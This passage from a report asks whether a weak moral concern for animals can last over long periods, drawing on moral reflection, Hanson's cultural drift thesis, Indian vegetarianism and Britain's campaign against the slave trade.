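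Reflection would increase voluntary giving. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, none of the 990 would give anything without reflection until she was 500 times richer. After reflection, the half who care more would start giving when they were 50 times richer. At 400 times today's income, they would give away seven-eighths of what they have instead of nothing.

The result is worse if people come to care about different things. Suppose reflection leaves the strength of everyone's concern unchanged, but half of the 990 come to want unspoiled wilderness and the other half come to want wild animals not to suffer. Each group now has 495 members, so a joint payment of one unit each is worth only 0.99 units to each member. Both groups stop paying, because neither cause has enough supporters to make a shared fund worthwhile.

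Some disagreement comes from mistakes about facts, so reflection isn't always a random walk. Someone who eats fish because she believes they feel nothing might change her mind if she learned that they do. If people now underestimate what animals feel, correcting such mistakes should increase concern for animals. This seems to me the best reason for hope here, but it depends on people wanting to be corrected.

 

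Forethought suspects that most people today would reject following the views they would hold after more reflection. When politicians choose advisers, they usually pick people who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Someone might buy her partner a birthday present even if she suspects that years of ethical study would convince her to spend the money on strangers. The 990 could likewise seek advice on how to act on their current views about hens without asking whether those views are right. Their weak concern might then last because they never examine it.

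### Cultures that drift

Preferences also change without reflection. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that cultural evolution worked well 300 years ago because there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, most of these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, among elites, into something close to a single world culture. Cultures hardly ever die out now, and people admire activists who change them. Hanson concludes that shared norms may be drifting away from what helps a society survive, and he sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign.

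Concern for animals could be part of such drift, since caring about animals doesn't obviously help anyone raise more children. If elites everywhere copy one another, this concern will tend to rise or fall everywhere at once. A hundred separate cultures would probably include a few that cared a great deal about animals and could bargain with the rest, whereas a single culture might contain no such group.

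Hanson expects small, fertile religious groups to take over within a few centuries if current trends continue. They would then become rich and peaceful and produce activists of their own, and culture would start to drift again. On that view, concern for animals might disappear and return several times.

He has considered two ways to stop the cycle, and neither seems to favour a weak moral preference. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that people will let market competition shape AI cultures more than it shapes human ones, which could make selection strong enough to end drift. But strong selection would remove concerns that slowed growth. In *On Evolved Values*, he predicts that enough further evolution would produce descendants who know that they simply value having more descendants. The only way he sees to avoid this is a strong world government that nearly stops evolution, and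 he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot.

A reader of another Hanson post, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, asked whether we would be better off if our culture had frozen in 1500. People then would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land. Hanson answers such objections by saying that lineages that don't reproduce disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. That is a fair point about survival, but it doesn't establish whether a particular change is good, and the changes since 1500 include both the first national laws against cruelty to animals and the factory farm.

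### Vegetarians in the West and in India

The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has hardly changed since 1999, although many individual vegetarians go back to eating meat. Suppose 5% of people are vegetarian at any time and keep to the diet for five years on average. Then 1% of the population gives it up each year, and another 1% has to take it up to keep the share stable. Over a 50-year adult life, as many as half of all people would be vegetarian at some point. The preference lasts because new people keep adopting it, so anything that made minds harder to change could either preserve it or stop new people from adopting it. These surveys also cover only 27 years, so they are weak evidence about the next thousand.

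In India, a preference against harming animals has lasted much longer. Jain and Buddhist teachers preached against harming animals about 2,500 years ago, and hundreds of millions of Indians eat no meat today. Families, castes and religious communities have passed the practice on without being able to copy minds exactly. Shared meals and marriage within the group have helped, as they have among the Amish.

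The surviving practice is mainly a rule about food, which people follow for reasons that include purity and social standing as well as kindness. India produces more milk than any other country and is among the largest producers of eggs. Most Indian states restrict the slaughter of cows, yet the country is a major exporter of buffalo meat. A practice can therefore survive for 100 generations while protecting only some of the animals that a general concern for suffering would cover.

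India is also a case that people notice because the tradition survived. Counting only surviving traditions would make moral minorities look far more durable than they are. The Cathars, for example, were a Christian sect in medieval France whose clergy refused meat. According to Forethought, the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

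### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

British abolition is the most encouraging precedent for a small moral movement. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) draws lessons from it for campaigners against animal farming. Activists founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, when British ships carried about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade 20 years later, and for the next 60 years Britain tried to stop other countries' slave trading.

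In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade took about 5,000 British lives and 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The items they list add up to 1.95%.) For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

Most of that 1.8% was business that Britain gave up, including the slave trade and exports to its sugar colonies. The navy, courts and diplomats cost only 0.05%. Adding the compensation paid to slave owners and the higher price of sugar brings that to about 0.4%, which is closer to what an ordinary family might have noticed. Even so, politicians argued about the naval patrols and tried several times to end them. *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who examined the votes and found that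 principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason Parliament kept the patrols going.

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown explains that antislavery feeling was already widespread by the 1780s, so the movement did not begin by changing what most people felt. People who were horrified by slavery usually did nothing about it. He thinks the best comparison is eating meat today, which he believes people know is cruel and unnecessary but do because everyone else does. In this report's terms, opposition to slavery was a modest preference long before it had any influence.

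The antislavery movement owed much of its influence to other aims. During the American Revolution, British and American politicians made slavery a political issue by blaming each other for it. Brown finds that nearly every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much to him. Kaufmann and Pape similarly argue that the religious Dissenters at the movement's core wanted above all to root out corruption in their own society. The Dissenters succeeded partly because mainstream parties sometimes needed their votes. A campaign for animals might therefore do best as part of something people want for their own country, such as cleaner rivers or healthier food.

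This history shows that a widely shared but weak preference can become an expensive national policy within a generation, and that the policy can outlast the people who started it. It can't show how often that happens, because Kaufmann and Pape chose the most expensive case they could find. Brown thinks the outcome depended on particular people and events, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British pressure on other countries. He adds that historians are better at explaining the past than at predicting the future.

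The timing of Britain's power mattered as much as the abolitionist movement did. Many Britons already thought slavery was wrong in 1780, but if Britain had been able to lock in its laws for the whole world that year, it would have locked in the slave trade, whereas by 1850 it would have locked in the ban on the trade.
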